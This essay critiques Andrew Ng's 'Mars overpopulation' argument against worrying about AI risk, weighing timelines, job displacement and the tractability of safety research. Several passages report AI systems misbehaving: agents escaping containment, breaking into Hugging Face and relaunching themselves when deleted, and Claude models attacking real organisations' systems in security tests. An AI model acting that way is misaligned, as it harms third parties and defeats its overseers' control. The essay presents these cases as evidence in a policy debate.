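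In March 2017, Lynch (2017) quoted Ng telling a Stanford business school audience that AI was "still extremely limited" relative to human intelligence. In January 2019, he said in Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers* that general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away and that nobody could see a clear route to it. He had given Fusion much the same range for AI turning evil, despite four years of rapid progress in between. The range is so wide that new evidence is unlikely to change it, which is also a reason not to rely on it.

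Ng still wanted people to discuss jobs. At Structure Data he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and suggested paying people to study and retrain. His prediction was early, as American unemployment kept falling until the pandemic of 2020, though particular trades may still have lost jobs.

Ng's account of why people talked about killer robots became more suspicious over time. In February 2015 he called the talk an unnecessary distraction and blamed nobody in particular. By January 2017 he was attributing a motive to AI researchers. In The Ringer's *Talking AI Disruption With the Man Who Built Google's 'Brain'*, he said they were tempted to "whitewash the issue" by pretending that the problem was evil robots, and he called this "a PR distraction from the real issue, which is job displacement". He gave no examples. The charge was odd, since the researchers most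 often quoted on killer robots at the time were, like Ng, telling the public not to worry about them.

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ng did not sign, though some of his former close colleagues did, including Dario Amodei, who had been one of his researchers at Baidu, and Ian Goodfellow, who had been his student.

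That December he told a US Senate forum that large companies were hyping fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new competitors, according to Constantin (2026) in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. He also put the chance of AI causing human extinction at roughly one in 10 million over a century.

That number is a much stronger claim than the Mars comparison. Someone who thought superintelligence unlikely this century might give it a 1% chance of arriving by then, and a 1% chance of killing everyone if it did. The combined risk would be one in 10,000, which is a thousand times Ng's figure. To get down to one in 10 million, he has to be almost certain that it won't arrive this century, or that it would be safe, or very confident of both. In 2015 he had told Garling that he didn't know what would happen in five years.

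The argument about motives had practical consequences in 2024, when California's legislature considered a bill requiring developers of advanced models to build in safety mechanisms such as a "kill switch". Ng had been content in 2016 to let other people sit on committees, but he campaigned against this proposal to act on what such committees might find. He told the Financial Times in June that the bill created "massive liabilities for science-fiction risks" and would frighten anyone who dared to innovate. Other critics feared it would harm small companies and developers who share their models openly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

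Ng may be right that some companies would welcome rules that burden their rivals, but he has financial interests too. Since 2018 he has run AI Fund, which started with $175 million to invest in AI start-ups, and in April 2024 he joined the board of Amazon. Start-ups generally do better under light regulation, so if a financial stake is enough to discredit a warning, it also discredits his reassurance.

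In September 2026 Ng told Bloomberg TV that the extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science". Constantin, of The Next Web, reports that he accused the industry of stoking such fears to win publicity and shape regulation, both earlier in the AI boom and now. The new wave of alarm had begun on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused former employers of gambling with people's lives. His resignation post reached 150 million views. It is a poor example of corporate publicity, because Coxon was accusing the companies, and The Next Web found people imitating one another rather than coordinating. Constantin also pointed out that European lawmakers had addressed both Ng's practical risks and the ones he dismisses. A single paragraph of the EU's AI Act covers cyberattacks, accidents in critical infrastructure, loss of control and models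 that copy themselves.

Ng sounded milder six weeks later in his letter in *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of The Batch, the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI. He repeated that people have long used fear-mongering to attract publicity or sway investors and politicians. But he also wrote that the AI community "has real problems to solve", and that it was worth asking from time to time "how worried we really should be".

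The news item below his letter describes AI agents that escaped containment at several laboratories that year. In one OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and built programs that relaunched themselves when deleted. In February 2015 Ng had said he saw no path for the software he and his colleagues wrote "to turn evil". These agents hadn't turned evil, but they had pursued their goals by means their developers never intended, which is much closer to what Bostrom and Russell had warned about. Ng's letter gives no date for human-level AI, so readers can't tell whether he still thinks it may be hundreds of years away.

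## Does the Mars comparison work as an argument?

The comparison is a fair explanation of why one engineer in 2015 chose to work on other things. It is a much weaker reason for everyone else to leave the problem alone, because that depends on how long preparation would take, and Ng didn't discuss this in the interviews. His reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. AI that turns against people is probably hundreds of years away, if it ever comes.
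2. Nothing in present software leads to it.
3. Nobody knows how to do useful work on it yet.
4. Job losses are a nearer and bigger problem.
5. So people shouldn't spend effort on it now.

Ng gave all four reasons to Fusion, but there he drew the conclusion only for himself.

### How far away is it?

Ng cited machine translation as evidence that human-level AI was far off. In the interview that Splinter hosts, he said that English-to-Chinese translation systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel texts in the world, more than any person could read in a lifetime. They still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of that material. He concluded that humans learn by a very different algorithm and that human-level AI would need new ideas.

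Ng gave another reason that September in an interview with Harris (2015), *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*. He said the talk of superintelligence was overblown partly because supervised learning was "such a narrow form of learning". He also considered natural conversation with a computer a distant goal, and doubted that a machine could cope with a caller who gave a phone number and then corrected the last digits.

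Ng was right that people learn from far less data than machines do, and that is still true. But it didn't follow that machines would stay behind until someone copied the way people learn. Today's language models translate well after training on much more text than the systems of 2015 did. They needed new ideas, as he said, but the main ones, the transformer and large-scale pretraining, arrived within about three years. Knowing that a technology needs an idea nobody has had yet, we can't tell much about how long it will take.

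How far off a problem is also doesn't settle, on its own, when to start working on it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell replied to Ng by name and argued that the right time to worry depends on both when a problem will arrive and how long a solution will take to prepare. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take. Waiting is safe in Ng's example because a Martian city would fill up visibly over decades, and its governors could respond as it grew.

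Astronomers would know the asteroid's date, of course, and nobody knew the date for superintelligence. That uncertainty makes an early start more attractive, as an illustrative case with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in 2015 someone thinks superintelligence is most likely centuries off, but gives it a 5% chance of arriving before 2035 and another 5% chance of arriving between 2035 and 2045. Suppose also that it takes 20 years to work out how to control it. Researchers who start in 2015 finish in 2035, and have a 5% chance of being too late. If they wait until 2025, they finish in 2045 and the chance is 10%. If superintelligence would have a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in an unprepared world, and preparation would halve that, then the delay adds

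5% × 10% × 50% = 0.25%

to the risk of extinction. That is one in 400, or an average of 20 million deaths in a world of eight billion people. Someone can agree with Ng that the danger is probably centuries away and still think that too high a price for saving some researchers' salaries.

But the answer depends heavily on how much the early work achieves. Suppose ten years of research on imaginary systems achieve only as much as one year of research on real ones. Starting in 2015 then brings the finish forward by one year instead of ten, and waiting adds only about one in 4,000 to the risk. If the early work achieves nothing, waiting adds no risk. Ng's claim that nobody could work on the problem productively therefore matters more than his claim about centuries.

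The claim about centuries now looks weak. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

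Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR put Anthropic's rate of progress at about twice its historical level and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is rough, and no figure between 1.3 and 3 times would have surprised METR. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model. This is a sign of fast progress, but also a reason not to trust the model's new dates very much.

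In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are far more sceptical. AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between these and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They also expect slow-moving people and organisations to hold back AI's effects on society. But they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. Even these sceptics don't argue that dangerous AI is centuries away. Slow adoption by hospitals or courts would delay many of AI's effects, but not necessarily an accident at the laboratory that builds the system.

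### Does a machine have to be evil?

When Ng said he saw no path from present software to evil AI, he relied on the distinction between intelligence and sentience that he also drew for Garling. He told Fusion that most of the people he talked to didn't think the field was on a path to sentience or consciousness. They may have been right, but a machine can do harm without being conscious.

LessWrong readers noticed this in March 2015. In the discussion under *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, one commenter complained that people were treating several issues as one: how soon powerful AI would arrive, whether it would turn evil as it does in Hollywood films, and whether high intelligence brings good goals with it. The commenter thought Ng had rejected the fears about the first two, but found it unclear what he believed about the third. Other users objected to the phrase "turn evil". One of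 them said the danger was a mismatch between a program and its programmers' values, or between the programmers' values and everyone else's.

The important question is about goals. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Russell gave the example that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. If the thesis is right, a system could become extremely capable while still pursuing a badly chosen goal, and Ng's distinction doesn't rule this out.

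One LessWrong user didn't think this made AI special, pointing out that fire had burnt people too and that nobody had needed to prove it safe before using it. Another answered that fire doesn't improve itself.

Ng made an awkward concession of his own in the Fusion interview while explaining why computers would come to look creative. He predicted that machines would become so powerful that people would no longer understand how a machine had reached "a novel move or conclusion". People who can't follow a machine's reasoning will find it harder to notice when it goes wrong.

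In 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* provided direct evidence of harm without malice. It describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them online. In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real-world harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

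The cases are a long way from an AI takeover. The models never strayed from the exercise, didn't hide what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop. Testers had asked them to carry out cyberattacks, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad, although most of the models in them probably had no internet access and so no opportunity to do the same. When Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

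Ng could fairly reply that Baidu's speech recogniser was never going to break into anything. He was talking about the software of 2015, and he was right about it. But the field was trying to build something more capable, which is why Russell called the Mars analogy false. It relies on the feeling that nobody would try to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were already investing heavily in more capable AI. Russell instead compared AI research to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. His comparison assumed that the research was heading towards superintelligence, which Ng disputed, so it would not have persuaded Ng in 2019. It fits much better now that, as Kapoor and colleagues note, many heads of AI companies predict a century's worth of progress within a few years.

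### Could anyone have done useful work?

Ng's best point was that he didn't know how to work productively on something so far off. On LessWrong, one user thought this was accurate even for someone who had looked into the subject. The commenter who had separated the three issues admitted that none of them addressed Ng's objection that he saw no fruitful open problem. But Ng's defender also pointed out that Ng hadn't asked whether unproductive work might be worth doing, and had chosen an analogy in which it obviously wasn't.

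Early research on a poorly understood problem is often unproductive in this sense, because much of it goes into finding out what the problem is. Research on AI safety still produced useful results sooner than Ng expected. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Ng's former colleague Dario Amodei, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking a person which of two short clips looked better. Bostrom and Russell had worried about how hard it is to state goals, and the method addressed this difficulty because nobody had to write down a formula for a good backflip. Companies later trained chatbots with the same technique.

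By 2026, people who wanted to make AI safer had plenty to work on and could learn from experiments. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that they had trained a model on a small set of chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. When they tested it on dilemmas it had to handle itself, using software tools, its rate of misbehaviour fell to zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, or on stories about AIs behaving admirably, also helped, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. This was a modest achievement on one test, and Anthropic disclosed the first of its break-ins about two months later.

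This evidence also partly supports Ng's view of the field in 2015. No model could discuss an ethical dilemma then, so nobody could have done the Kutasov experiments. But he was wrong to tie useful work to a danger hundreds of years off. Researchers could learn that the problem had become workable only by trying to work on it, and they would have learned this later if everyone had followed his example.

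### Do jobs matter more?

Ng told Fusion that smarter machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields, much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. Eleven years later, the American figures show a moderate effect at most. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported an estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. Companies had mostly held back on hiring rather than laid people off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while the share across the wider economy hardly changed.

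AI may not be the main cause. The researchers also pointed to higher interest rates and to companies reversing their heavy pandemic hiring. A week later Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that openings had risen in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Both fields seem to be among the most exposed to AI. Layoffs were near historic lows. One month's openings can't offset a shortfall that built up over years, but they make it harder to say that the displacement Ng expected has arrived.

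Even if Ng was right about jobs, his conclusion holds only if work on extinction risk takes effort away from employment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence of this kind of distraction and found little. Governor Newsom, for example, signed laws on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered job displacement, bias and fraud. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 open letter, so the paper isn't from a neutral party, but readers can check these examples.

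Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction. But unemployment and AI alignment mostly need different people. A researcher who knows how neural networks learn can help with alignment but would probably be a poor choice to design unemployment insurance.

### What is left of Ng's case?

A sceptic today would do better to drop the timescale of centuries and the word "evil", and argue from human carelessness instead. Swoboda and colleagues grant that people can reduce many serious risks from AI by dealing with familiar failings, such as designers who overlook consequences and users who trust a system too much. The Anthropic break-ins are a good example, since the models reached real companies only because of a human mistake. Better security and regulation are worth having anyway, and work on them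 can start without a theory of superintelligence.

Kapoor and colleagues similarly want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and they consider society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected. Their outlook comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the view that AI is a separate species. The sceptic can add that humanity will pass several checkpoints before any catastrophe, beginning with the decision whether to build a superintelligent system.

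This is a far better argument than the Mars comparison, but it doesn't show that work on superintelligence is a waste. Someone would have to show why society can't do both. People may also need to study the extreme cases to learn which kinds of carelessness are most dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after superintelligence arrives are nearly worthless, because such a system would foresee attempts to shut it down. The earlier checkpoint is more promising, but it requires developers to recognise a dangerous system in time and agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

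If AI is already speeding up AI research, the time between a clear warning and the danger may be short. Waiting is then reasonable only if somebody is already watching for the warning and has worked out what to do when it comes, so even the best version of Ng's case depends on other people doing that work.
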